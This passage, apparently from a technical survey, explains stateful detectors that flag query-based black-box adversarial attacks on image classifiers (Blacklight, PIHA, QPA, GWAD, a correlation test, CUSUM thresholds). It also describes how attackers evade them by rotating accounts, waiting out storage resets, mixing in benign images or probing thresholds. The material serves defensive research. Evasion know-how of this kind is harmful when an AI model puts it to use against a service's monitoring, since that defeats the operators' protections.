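The same detector also works against adversarial reprogramming, a different kind of misuse in which an attacker makes somebody else's classifier do a new task by surrounding each input with a specially computed frame. Zheng and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier to grade medical images in this way, estimating gradients from queries. The detector raised 83% to 97% of the alarms possible with k = 50. When the attacker first prepared the frame on a surrogate model and sent fewer queries, the detector raised 68% to 89%.

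A smaller k would allow an earlier alarm. Chen, Carlini and Wagner chose 50 because the distance threshold that keeps false positives at 0.1% rises steeply with k up to about that point, then levels off. With a higher threshold, attackers must keep their queries further apart to avoid detection. The 50-query delay is mostly needed to catch attackers who spread their queries out, since a much lower threshold would catch unmodified attacks. In a version of the detector that measured distance on raw pixels, the threshold was 5.07, while the usual NES probes averaged 0.032 from their neighbours.

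### Matching fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, can raise an alarm at the second query because it needs only one close match. It represents each image by a fingerprint, which it computes in four steps:

1. It adds a secret random image, called a salt, to the query. It wraps any value that exceeds the scale back to the beginning, divides every value by 50 and rounds down. Most small changes disappear in the rounding.
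2. It writes all the values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 overlapping segments. For ImageNet the window is 50 values long.
3. It turns each segment into a number with a one-way hash function. Identical segments always get the same number, and segments that differ at all get unrelated ones.
4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers. Since hash values are effectively random, this amounts to a random sample of the segments, but two copies of an image yield the same sample.

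Blacklight flags the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any single earlier query.

A small example shows why this separates near-copies from unrelated images. It uses three images of eight pixels each, with no salt and segments of three values, and keeps the four highest hashes for each image. The hash values are made up.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
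| Pixel values | 12, 60, 71, 130, 138, 210, 198, 95 | 14, 58, 73, 128, 141, 212, 201, 93 | 180, 175, 90, 40, 35, 120, 60, 20 |
| After rounding | 0 1 1 2 2 4 3 1 | 0 1 1 2 2 4 4 1 | 3 3 1 0 0 2 1 0 |
| Segments | 011, 112, 122, 224, 243, 431 | 011, 112, 122, 224, 244, 441 | 331, 310, 100, 002, 021, 210 |
| Hashes | 83, 17, 64, 91, 38, 72 | 83, 17, 64, 91, 55, 29 | 46, 88, 12, 69, 95, 33 |
| Fingerprint | 91, 83, 72, 64 | 91, 83, 64, 55 | 95, 88, 69, 46 |

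Each pixel in B is within 3 of the corresponding pixel in A. Rounding removes seven of the eight changes. The exception is the seventh pixel, which goes from 198 to 201, moving into the next bin and altering the two segments that contain it. The fingerprints of A and B share three hashes out of four, while A and C share none. If the alarm requires more than two matches, B triggers it and C does not.

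The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how close two real queries must be to match. A value that changes by c levels has a chance of c/50 of crossing into another bin, so a segment of 20 values stays unchanged with probability (1 − c/50)²⁰. Half the segments stay unchanged when c is about 1.7. With its CIFAR-10 settings, Blacklight should therefore match two images whose values differ by up to about 1.7 levels, if the change is spread evenly over the image. A typical NES probe moves each value by only about a quarter of a level, which leaves about 90% of segments unchanged.

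### How soon Blacklight raises an alarm

In their 2020 preprint, Li and colleagues reported a first alarm after two to six queries for most attacks, and after an average of fewer than 40 for the Boundary Attack. In the 2022 published version, which covers eight attacks and four datasets, the first alarm came after two to eight queries for seven of the attacks, and after 18 to 42 for Boundary, depending on the dataset. The table shows four of the attacks from the 2022 version, with the average number of queries a successful attack needed without a defence.

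| Attack | Starts from | CIFAR-10: first alarm | CIFAR-10: queries needed | ImageNet: first alarm | ImageNet: queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES with scores | the original | 2 | 12,621 | 2 | 11,201 |
| NES with labels only | an image of the target class | 2 | 67,126 | 2 | 63,492 |
| HopSkipJump | an image of the target class | 7 | 1,205 | 7 | 12,402 |
| Boundary | an image of the target class | 25 | 6,082 | 42 | 67,356 |

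The lead time is over a thousand queries in every row. Even the Boundary attack, the slowest to trigger an alarm, had completed less than 1% of its run when the alarm came.

The preprint attributes Boundary's late alarm to its starting point, an image of the target class. That can't be the whole explanation, since HopSkipJump and label-only NES start there too and trigger an alarm by the seventh query. The attacks differ in how soon they send two queries that are close together. Label-only NES immediately queries images close to its starting image. HopSkipJump begins with a binary search, which halves the distance between queries each time. If the starting image and the original differ by 70 levels per value, the sixth halving moves the image by 1.1 levels, which is close enough for a match on CIFAR-10 by the estimate above. The Boundary Attack has no such search, and each inward step is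 a fraction of the remaining distance to the original. Its early steps are therefore large when it starts far away, and they shrink only as the attack advances. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the late alarm to Boundary's slow progress towards the original.

Attacks may become much more efficient, so Li and colleagues also thinned recorded CIFAR-10 runs to ten evenly spaced queries, as if an attack could succeed with so few. Blacklight still detected 95% of score-based NES runs and 91% of HopSkipJump runs, but only 48% of Boundary runs and 31% of label-only NES runs.

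They then considered an attacker who could work out the exact gradient from the model's answers but had to submit every candidate. Blacklight detected 81% of these PGD runs, which averaged about three queries each. Zhou and Patel's stateless detector had flagged only 7% of CIFAR-10 inputs after five steps of a similar attack. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that even a three-step attack can be detected early if the defender receives the input from each step.

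### One alarm per run, or most of its queries

The detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner empties its history after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. In an example from Li and colleagues, it flagged 6 of an attacker's 328 queries. The attacker opened a new account after each alarm and completed the attack with the 322 queries that were answered.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the attacker loses when an alarm goes off. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that each new account would require something like a valid credit card or phone number, and they measured the defense's success by the number of accounts an attacker would need. The Boundary Attack would need 288 accounts to produce one adversarial example. If accounts are free, the share of queries caught matters more.

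Blacklight flagged at least 96% of queries for seven of the eight attacks in its 2022 evaluation. For the eighth, Boundary, it flagged 95% on ImageNet but about 64% on the other three datasets. When the system refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower detection rates for Blacklight on some attacks. The team ran it against six attacks, mixed into a stream in which 99% of the queries were benign. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 98% of NES queries and 95% of HopSkipJump queries, close to the original results. But it flagged only 3% of Boundary queries, compared with 95% in the original evaluation, and 5% of queries from SurFree, compared with 98%. SurFree searches along random directions without estimating a gradient. Part of the difference may be that Li, Zhang and colleagues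 used untargeted versions of Boundary and SurFree, while the original evaluation chose a target label for every run.

In those same tests, Blacklight raised its first alarm after about nine queries for Boundary and eight for SurFree. By that measure alone, it would have appeared to handle both attacks well.

### Perceptual hashing

Changing a single value in a segment can completely change that segment's hash in Blacklight's fingerprint. Perceptual hashing instead uses an encoding that changes little as long as the picture looks much the same. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) applies it to query-based attacks. As Hooda and colleagues describe the method, it first blurs the image slightly to average out pixel-level noise, then keeps only the hue of each pixel, discarding how vivid or bright the colour is. It then adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and computes a local binary pattern,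 a code that records whether each block has a higher or lower value than its neighbours.

Each step removes information that an attacker could easily change. Brightening the whole picture does not change its hue, and weak random noise largely cancels out within a block of 49 pixels. But the method depends on colour. Li, Zhang and colleagues could not get good results with it on the greyscale digits of MNIST, so they used Blacklight's fingerprint there instead.

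In their comparison, PIHA raised its first alarm after an average of 5.0 queries, against 5.1 for Blacklight, and flagged 77% of attack queries on the three colour datasets. It flagged 35% of the Boundary attack's queries on ImageNet, far more than Blacklight did, but only 6% of SurFree's, about the same as Blacklight. Against NES on ImageNet, PIHA raised its first alarm after nine queries and Blacklight after two, so a less sensitive encoding doesn't guarantee an earlier alarm.

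### Linking the whole sequence

Both Blacklight and PIHA judge a new query by its single closest match. An attacker who learns roughly where the threshold lies can keep each query just far enough from all the others. Query Provenance Analysis, or QPA, addresses this by adding up weak similarities over the whole sequence:

1. It encodes the query, normally with PIHA's method, and finds the most similar earlier query.
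2. If the similarity exceeds a low threshold, it links the two and gives the link a weight equal to the share of hashes they have in common. It sets this threshold from about 1,000 benign images, at a level that only the most similar tenth of comparisons among them exceed.
3. It adds up the weights in each connected group of queries. This sum is the group's anomaly score.
4. A statistical test for outliers picks out the groups with unusually high scores.
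5. A small neural network then examines the shape of each suspicious group that has reached the minimum size of 15 queries, and decides whether it looks like an attack.

The sum in step 3 is important because it can expose an attack whose queries each only weakly match an earlier one. Suppose an attacker sends 100 queries, each after the first sharing 30% of its hashes with an earlier one, while two ordinary users happen to send pictures that share 60%. An alarm that triggers when two queries share at least 50% would flag the innocent pair and miss the attack. An average would also rank the innocent pair as more suspicious. The sums are 99 × 0.3 = 29.7 for the attack and 0.6 for the pair, so the attack stands out clearly.

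Shape matters because benign queries can form groups by accident. The probes in a gradient-estimating attack form a star around each position of the candidate, and the stars form a chain. Accidental groups lack this structure. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the neural network, the false positive rate in their HopSkipJump tests rose from about zero to 5.3%.

QPA flagged 96% of attack queries on average, including 99% for Boundary and SurFree on ImageNet, two attacks that Blacklight and PIHA had detected poorly. The gain was clearest against OARS, an adaptive attack that uses a detector's decisions to find its threshold. In one NES run modified with OARS, 97% of queries escaped Blacklight and 99% escaped PIHA. No single query crossed the usual similarity threshold during QPA's run either, but the score for the group of queries kept rising until it triggered an alarm.

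The researchers trained the neural network on sample runs of the same six attacks they used in the tests, so the results do not show how well it would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

QPA is also slower to raise an alarm. Its first alarm came after 20 queries on average, four times as many as for Blacklight or PIHA, largely because it waits for a group to reach the minimum size. The delay hardly matters for an attack that needs 13,000 queries, as HopSkipJump did on ImageNet, but it matters more for untargeted attacks on small images. On CIFAR-10, SurFree needed an average of 167 queries, and QPA's first alarm came after 45. Some CIFAR-10 runs of two other attacks succeeded within ten queries, before QPA could have examined the group.

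### Whose queries to compare

Chen, Carlini and Wagner compare queries only within one account. This keeps each search small, and an alarm identifies the account to ban. But an attacker could avoid detection by rotating accounts, because with k = 50, an account that sends only 30 queries can never trigger an alarm.

A shared store closes this gap, but searching it has to be fast enough. When Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into a single history for the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, checking one new query took 12 seconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds because it looks up each of the query's 50 hashes in a table and finds the earlier queries that share the most hashes. The time hardly depends on how many queries the table holds.

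Speed is a bigger obstacle than storage. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, while an encoding by Chen, Carlini and Wagner takes up only about half a kilobyte but is far slower to search. A very large service would still need a lot of storage. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process 300 million images a day, which would produce about 480 gigabytes of Blacklight fingerprints daily. Their timing tests covered only up to a million queries.

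A shared store also compares queries from unrelated users. If two people upload the same popular picture, their fingerprints match perfectly. Before measuring false positives, Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates, about 1,000 in each set of 80,000 Flickr photographs. A working service would need a rule for such duplicates, and it would still receive near-identical benign images, such as successive video frames.

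### How long to keep them

No defender can store queries forever, and an attacker can exploit any storage limit. Chen, Carlini and Wagner worked out what this would require of an attacker who uses one account and knows exactly which query would set off the next alarm. Their most effective attack would trigger 97 alarms if the attacker did not exploit the limit.

If the store holds the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can flush it by sending 10,000 unrelated images before each alarm. That takes about 970,000 queries, or roughly $1,500 at the price Google charged at the time. If the store keeps every query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait out that period 97 times, which takes more than a year. A time limit is harder to defeat because the attacker cannot pay to shorten the wait. It also needs little storage, since at Google's limit of 1,800 requests a minute, an account could fill at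 most 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours.

Shared stores fill up faster, so their designers propose resetting them more often. Blacklight would clear its store every day or two. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker on CIFAR-10 who paused whenever the system rejected a query and resumed after the next reset. HopSkipJump, the fastest of the five attacks they tried, needed 1,092 resets, or about three years at one a day. The attacker got little more than one answer between resets because the second query usually matched the first.

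QPA also resets every 24 hours, but its first alarm comes later, so an attacker can send more queries undetected in each period. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who sent 20 queries a day would need 333 days, which they consider unrealistic. That estimate uses the average length of all their attacks, 6,721 queries. SurFree on CIFAR-10 took only 167 queries and sent 45 before the first alarm, so by the same calculation it would need less than four days. Blacklight raised its first alarm against this attack after about ten queries, so the attack would take a little over two weeks. A defender who expects attacks this short would have to keep queries for weeks, or at least keep the suspicious groups when deleting the rest.

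## Detecting an attack from the pattern of changes between queries

Frames from a fixed camera look like an attack to a detector that only measures similarity. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences, each of 50 successive camera stills. It flagged all 100 with its recommended settings for CIFAR-10 and 96 with those for ImageNet. It also flagged most sequences that repeated one picture with new random noise added each time. When they tuned its settings for accuracy, these false alarms disappeared, but Blacklight caught only 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

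A detector can't use similarity to tell a camera from an attacker if both send pictures that are equally alike. It may do better by looking at why each picture differs from the last. Camera frames change because something moves or the light alters, while attack queries change because an algorithm adds random noise or reacts to the model's answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the attacker's movement "spread and advance", since the probes spread out around a candidate and the candidate then advances. A detector can look for the spread in the differences between successive images, or for the advance in the model's successive outputs.

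### Delta similarity

Park and colleagues take the first approach, with a measure they call delta similarity. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the queries in order of arrival, the change from one to the next is δ_i = x_{i+1} − x_i. Delta similarity is the cosine of the angle between two successive changes:

$$DS_i = \frac{\delta_i \cdot \delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta_{i+1}\rVert}$$

Calculating each value takes three consecutive queries, which give two changes to compare. The value is 1 if the second change is in the same direction as the first, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if the second is in exactly the opposite direction.

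The size of the changes cancels out, so an attacker who spaces the probes further apart to get past Blacklight leaves the angles unchanged.

Some attack steps produce predictable values. A binary search moves back and forth along one line, so each value is either 1 or −1. SimBA, a simple score-based attack, adds a small change in one direction and tries the reverse if that doesn't help. The reversal gives −1, and a move from a successful change to a new direction gives 0. Park and colleagues found peaks at −1 and 0 in SimBA's queries.

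### Why random probes give −0.5

Most attack queries are random probes, and their values are less obvious. Suppose an attacker running HopSkipJump sends three probes around the same candidate x, namely x + εu₁, x + εu₂ and x + εu₃, where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent random patterns and ε here is just the size of the noise. The two changes are

$$\delta_1 = \varepsilon(u_2 - u_1), \qquad \delta_2 = \varepsilon(u_3 - u_2)$$

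The candidate has dropped out, so the result doesn't depend on the picture. The middle probe, u₂, appears in both changes with opposite signs.

The rest follows from a property of random patterns with thousands of values: they almost always have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other. For patterns of +1s and −1s the size of a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values), a bound that Park and colleagues use implies that the cosine between two of them lies outside ±0.072 less than 0.1% of the time. The products u₁·u₂, u₂·u₃ and u₁·u₃ are therefore close to zero. If each pattern has length r, the product δ₁·δ₂ is about −ε²r², and each change has length √2·εr. Dividing gives

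$$DS \approx \frac{-\varepsilon^2 r^2}{(\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon r)^2} = -0.5$$

which is an angle of 120°. Three patterns at exact right angles show the same thing on a small scale. For (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the changes are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Their product is −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine is −0.5.

The NES attack sends its probes in mirrored pairs: x + εu₁, x − εu₁, x + εu₂, x − εu₂ and so on. The first change is −2εu₁ and the second is ε(u₁ + u₂). Their product is −2ε²r², and their lengths are 2εr and √2·εr, so

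$$DS \approx \frac{-2\varepsilon^2 r^2}{2\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon^2 r^2} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.707$$

or 135°. The next value, between ε(u₁ + u₂) and −2εu₂, is the same.

This second figure depends on the order in which the attacker sends the probes. In their pseudocode for NES, Ilyas and colleagues put each probe next to its mirror image, but in their text they also describe an order with all the mirror images in the second half of the batch. In that order, almost every value is −0.5, and only the two where the mirror images begin are −0.707. Any order gives the same gradient estimate, so a detector should not rely on a peak at −0.707 to recognise NES.

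### The average does not separate attacks from ordinary traffic

Unrelated photographs also have an average delta similarity of about −0.5, because the two differences between three successive images both involve the middle one. Park and colleagues measured a mean of −0.494 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A detector therefore can't use the average alone to distinguish an attack from ordinary queries.

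The values cluster much more tightly for random probes than for photographs. Photographs have skies, dark corners and large areas of one colour, so two of them can be quite similar or nearly opposite, and the angles vary widely. The variance of 0.148 that Park and colleagues measured corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.39. For random probes on an image of the same size, the algebra above implies a standard deviation of only about 0.01. If the benign values follow a bell curve, about one in ten falls within 0.05 of −0.5, compared with practically every value from a batch of probes.

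Video can produce almost any delta similarity value. A scene that brightens steadily gives values near 1, because each change continues the last. But if the camera points at a still scene and its sensor adds fresh noise to every frame, the frames are one picture plus independent random patterns, just like HopSkipJump's probes, and delta similarity can't distinguish the two. Real video usually contains movement too, but Park and colleagues found that successive film frames set off more false alarms than their other benign traffic.

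### A histogram and a small classifier

GWAD, the detector that Park and colleagues built on this measure, collects the last 256 values of delta similarity and counts how many fall into each narrow interval between −1 and 1. It feeds this histogram to a small neural network with 201 inputs and seven outputs, one for benign traffic and one for each of six attacks: Boundary, HopSkipJump, NES, SimBA, Sign-OPT and Sign-Flip.

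To make the training data, Park and colleagues ran each attack for 5,000 queries on ten CIFAR-10 images, without stopping when it succeeded, and took 150 histograms from random points in each run. For the benign class, they drew values from four bell curves centred on 0 or −0.5, with variances like those of ordinary traffic, rather than using real images. The network therefore learned to distinguish attack histograms with a few sharp peaks from benign ones with a broad hump.

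The picture cancels out of the calculation, so the detector should carry over to other data. After training on CIFAR-10 attacks, it assigned 97% of ImageNet histograms to the correct class and detected every attack, including those it misclassified. Simpler classifiers also worked. A support vector machine classified HopSkipJump, NES and SimBA perfectly but got only 84% right on Sign-OPT, which has a less regular pattern because it uses 28% of its queries for line searches.

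The main test ran the six attacks against two networks, one for each dataset. GWAD detected more than 99% of the histograms from every attack. In a comparison over 100,000 attack queries on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.98% of the Boundary Attack's queries, while Blacklight caught 24% and PIHA caught 38%.

GWAD does much worse on Square Attack, a score-based method that recolours random square patches and keeps the changes that help. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), found that GWAD flagged 8.7% of the queries at a small perturbation budget and 0.7% at a larger one. According to the derivation, delta similarities cluster tightly only if each change combines thousands of independent random numbers. A square patch has just a position and a colour, so its delta similarities probably scatter enough to resemble the broad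 hump of ordinary traffic. Square Attack was also not among the six attacks in GWAD's training data, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because GWAD caught 100% of the queries from QEBA and SurFree, which it had never seen either.

### How long the window takes to fill

The 99% figure is a poor measure of how early GWAD can raise an alarm. Park and colleagues let each attack run until it used up its query budget and checked the detector at 500 random points along the way. In a run of 100,000 queries, only one or two of those points would fall within the first 258. A detector that missed the attack throughout those 258 queries could still score 99.7%.

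A full window of 256 values takes 258 queries, because the first value needs three queries and each later one needs one more. Without a defence, Sign-OPT took an average of 2,221 queries to succeed in Park and colleagues' tests. If GWAD fired as soon as its window was full, the alarm would come 12% of the way through an average run, with a lead time of about 1,960 queries. That is later than Blacklight, which usually fires within ten queries, but early enough to stop the attack.

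A detector has less time to catch shorter attacks. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Square Attack needed 346 queries on average against an ImageNet model, so filling the window would take three quarters of the run. SurFree's short runs on CIFAR-10 would usually end before the window was full.

A smaller window shortens the wait at little apparent cost. Park and colleagues varied its size while monitoring 10,000 queries each from HopSkipJump and Sign-Flip:

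| Values in the window | Queries to fill it | Share of a 2,221-query run | HopSkipJump: detected | HopSkipJump: named correctly | Sign-Flip: detected | Sign-Flip: named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 | 0.8% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 85.1% |
| 64 | 66 | 3.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 95.8% |
| 256 | 258 | 11.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The large window mainly helps the network identify which attack is running. A defender who only wants to know whether an attack is under way could use a window of 16 values and have an answer after 18 queries. However, Park and colleagues give no false positive rates with these figures, and a histogram of 16 values looks spiky whatever produced it. Ali and colleagues also tried the 16-value window on Square Attack, and the share of queries flagged rose to 42% and 36% at the two budgets. The shorter window may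 be picking up a real pattern, or it may just flag more queries of every kind.

It is also unclear what GWAD does before the window is full. Ali and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't address this. To favor the detector, they filled the window before the attack began its search, so even the low rates above were measured without a start-up delay.

On a running service, the window would usually already hold values from earlier benign queries, which the attack's values would gradually replace. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues mixed benign images into an attack, and detection stayed perfect until the benign images outnumbered the attack queries by three to two. If attack values in 40% of the window are enough, GWAD would raise an alarm after about 100 attack queries. This is only an estimate, because a block of attack values at the end of a window isn't quite the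 same as a mixture throughout.

### Traffic from other users

That calculation assumes the attack queries arrive one after another, but on a service with many users, other people's queries arrive between them. Delta similarity is very sensitive to these interruptions because each value depends on three successive queries. If attack queries make up a share p of the traffic and arrive at random, the probability that all three belong to the attack is p³, which is 6.4% when p is 40% and one in a million when p is 1%.

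The interrupted values don't help either. When one ordinary photograph falls between two near-copies of the candidate, the second change almost reverses the first, which gives a value of about −1. When two near-copies follow a photograph, a large change is followed by a tiny one in a random direction, which gives a value of about 0. As the share of other traffic grows, these cases also become rare, and the histogram becomes that of ordinary images.

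An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately by mixing benign images into the attack queries. With two benign images for every attack query, GWAD's detection rate fell to about 80%. With 100 benign images after every 10 attack queries, it fell to at most 0.12% across four attacks and two datasets. Only 8 of every 110 values then come from the attack alone. The extra images cost the attacker money but don't set the attack back. With two and a half benign images per attack query, Sign-OPT's average query count rose from 2,221 to 7,095.

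Comparing queries only within one account would remove other users' traffic, but not images that the attacker adds. Park and colleagues instead put a similarity filter, called the Screener, in front of GWAD:

1. It shrinks each query to 32 by 32 pixels and marks the edges of objects, which leaves 1,024 yes-or-no values.
2. It compares this outline with those of the last 100 queries. For each pair it counts the pixels that are an edge in only one of the two, and divides by the total number of edge pixels in both. Identical outlines give 0, and outlines with no edges in common give 1.
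3. If the result is below a threshold for any earlier query, the new query goes on to GWAD. Otherwise the filter leaves it out.

Small perturbations barely change an image's edges, so the Screener can match attack queries to each other and remove ordinary photographs, which have no match. The attack queries are then consecutive again, and the changes from one to the next have the usual angles between them. In tests on HopSkipJump, the Screener removed all the added benign images and passed on more than 99.5% of the attack queries. With ten benign images per attack query, the detection rate returned to between 99.2% and 99.95%.

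The filter must also handle attackers who work on two images at once. If the queries alternate between the images, each change roughly reverses the previous one, so delta similarity stays near −1. Park and colleagues extended the Screener to sort queries into separate channels by similarity and compute the values within each channel. They report a preliminary accuracy of over 99% for two parallel attacks.

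A queue of 100 outlines is too short for a busy service. If one query in 1,000 belongs to the attack, the last 100 queries contain an earlier attack query only about 10% of the time. A queue of 1,000, the longest that Park and colleagues tried, raises this to 63%. A large service would need a store that reaches much further back, such as Blacklight's table of fingerprints. It could then use a looser matching threshold than Blacklight's, because a match would only send the query on for a second check.

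### Testing the model's answers over time

Lee and colleagues also begin with a similarity filter, but then examine the model's outputs instead of the images. Their filter works much like Li and colleagues' fingerprints, with wider rounding bins and some randomness in the rounding, so that looser copies match and an attacker has more trouble predicting which ones. It sorts similar queries into groups. When a group reaches 15 queries, the second phase starts:

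1. The detector notes which label the model gave to the first query in the group.
2. It lists the model's confidence in that label for every query in the group, in order of arrival.
3. It tests whether the confidence values are correlated over time, and flags the group if they are.

The defender has these confidence values even if the service returns only labels, so the method can also be used against decision-based attacks.

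In an adaptive search, successive confidence values are correlated because each candidate is built on the previous one. SimBA, for example, keeps a change if it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then makes the next change on top of it. If the confidence is 0.90 after one step, it will be close to 0.90 after the next and probably a little lower. Consecutive values are therefore similar, with high values early in the run and low values later. Lee and colleagues argue that the frames of a quiet surveillance feed lack this dependence because the confidence moves up and down with small differences between frames, so one frame's value is of little use for predicting the next.

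They measure this with the Ljung-Box test, a standard test for correlation in a time series. For n confidence values, it computes

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

where r_k is the correlation between each value and the one k queries earlier, and h is the largest gap considered. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a Q at least this large if the values were not correlated at all. Lee and colleagues flag a group if the p-value is below 0.025.

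The formula shows why the test needs a minimum number of queries. Suppose successive values have a correlation of 0.6, and the test considers only a gap of one. With 5 queries, Q is 3.15 and the p-value is 0.076. With 10 queries the p-value is 0.028, just above the chosen threshold of 0.025, and with 15 it is 0.010. In the paper's trials on Square Attack, this threshold caught every attack sequence of 15 queries and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones, close to the 2.5% it should produce. A stricter threshold of 0.01 caught only 52% of the attacks.

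### Results of the two-phase method

For the main test, Lee and colleagues shuffled 5,000 ordinary images together with 2,000 camera stills, then inserted the first 50 queries of an attack in their original order. They tried five attacks: Boundary, HopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump designed to get past Blacklight, Square Attack and SimBA. These are the averages:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: true positive rate | CIFAR-10: false positive rate | ImageNet: true positive rate | ImageNet: false positive rate |
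| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-phase method | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned settings | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Lee and colleagues summarise their false positive rate as "at most 0.06", which is the ImageNet average; the rate reached 0.09 in the test with the Boundary Attack. They also define the rate in two ways, as the share of benign queries that are flagged and as the share of flagged queries that are benign. With 7,000 benign queries in the stream, a rate of 0.06 would mean 420 false flags under the first definition and far fewer under the second. The comparison with Blacklight holds under either definition, since both detectors received the same queries.

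These results are better evidence of early detection than GWAD's, because the detector saw only the first 50 queries of each attack. It identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues report that an undefended HopSkipJump run takes 20,000 to 24,000 queries, so 45 queries is about 0.2% of a run. The second phase does require the detector to wait for a few dozen queries, much as QPA does.

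The camera results depend on the model's confidence values being at most weakly correlated from one frame to the next. Shuffling the frames ensured this in the main test by removing any gradual change in the video. A separate test used successive stills, and the method flagged none of 100 such sequences on either dataset. But a sunset or a car driving slowly through the picture would shift the model's confidence steadily from frame to frame, and a higher frame rate would make neighbouring values more alike. The Ljung-Box test detects correlation from any source, so a defender would have to try it on the feeds the service receives.

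The method also flagged none of the 100 sequences made of one picture with fresh random noise, on either dataset. Lee and colleagues count these as benign because an attacker might send such copies to flood the detector with false alarms. But they closely resemble the probes HopSkipJump sends around a single candidate. While the candidate stays fixed, no probe depends on the model's answer to another, so their confidence values should be uncorrelated. The method still caught HopSkipJump, probably because the attack's first 50 queries include the move from the starting image to the decision boundary, which shifts the model's confidence. NES should be easier to catch, although Lee and colleagues did not test it, because when a probe raises the confidence, the probe with the opposite noise usually lowers it, which gives successive values a correlation of about −0.5.

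GWAD should classify the noisy copies the opposite way, since their delta similarities cluster at −0.5. It responds to how the probes spread around a candidate, while the correlation test responds mostly to how the candidate moves. A long batch of probes around one candidate would therefore trigger GWAD first, and an attack like Square Attack, which can move its candidate after any query, would trigger the correlation test.

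## Setting the alarm threshold: earlier warnings against false alarms

Every detector needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A lower threshold raises the alarm earlier, but more benign queries cross it. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s as quickest change detection. They assume that a stream of observations follows one probability distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. They then look for the rule that detects the change soonest at a given rate of false alarms. Here, the observations are the queries that reach a model, and the change is the start of an attack.

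### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a detector gives each query a score x. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of that score for benign queries and f₁(x) its density for attack queries. The log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), is positive if the score is more typical of an attack and negative if it is more typical of ordinary use. The CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total of these ratios:

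$$W_n = \max\Big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\Big), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises the alarm when the total, W, reaches a threshold. Benign queries lower W on average, and attack queries raise it. W can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative total that would delay the alarm during a later attack.

Take scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for benign queries and on 2 for attack queries. The log-likelihood ratio is then 2x − 2. In this made-up stream, the attack begins at query 4 and the threshold is 13.8:

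| Query | Sender | Score | Evidence | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ordinary user | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | ordinary user | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | ordinary user | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | attacker | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | attacker | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 | attacker | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 7 | attacker | 2.9 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 8 | attacker | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| 9 | attacker | 2.6 | 3.2 | 14.0 |

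The alarm comes at the sixth attack query, although none of the scores is remarkable by itself. A detector that judged each score separately and allowed one false alarm per million queries would need a threshold of 4.75. An attacker would send about 340 of these queries, on average, before one scored above that threshold.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 as an improvement on factory control charts, which judged each measurement alone. He wanted a practical method and did not prove it was optimal. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the later proofs. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed measuring a rule by its worst-case average delay, which assumes that the change comes at the worst possible time and that the earlier measurements are those that delay detection the most. He showed that CUSUM approaches the smallest possible delay as false alarms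 become rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, meaning that no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay.

### How long the evidence takes to build up

When false alarms are rare, the delay of the best possible rule is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where γ is the average number of queries between false alarms and D is the average log-likelihood ratio of an attack query. D is known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each query carries about the attack. A threshold of ln γ is enough to keep false alarms as rare as γ requires. For bell curves like those above, D is half the square of the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations.

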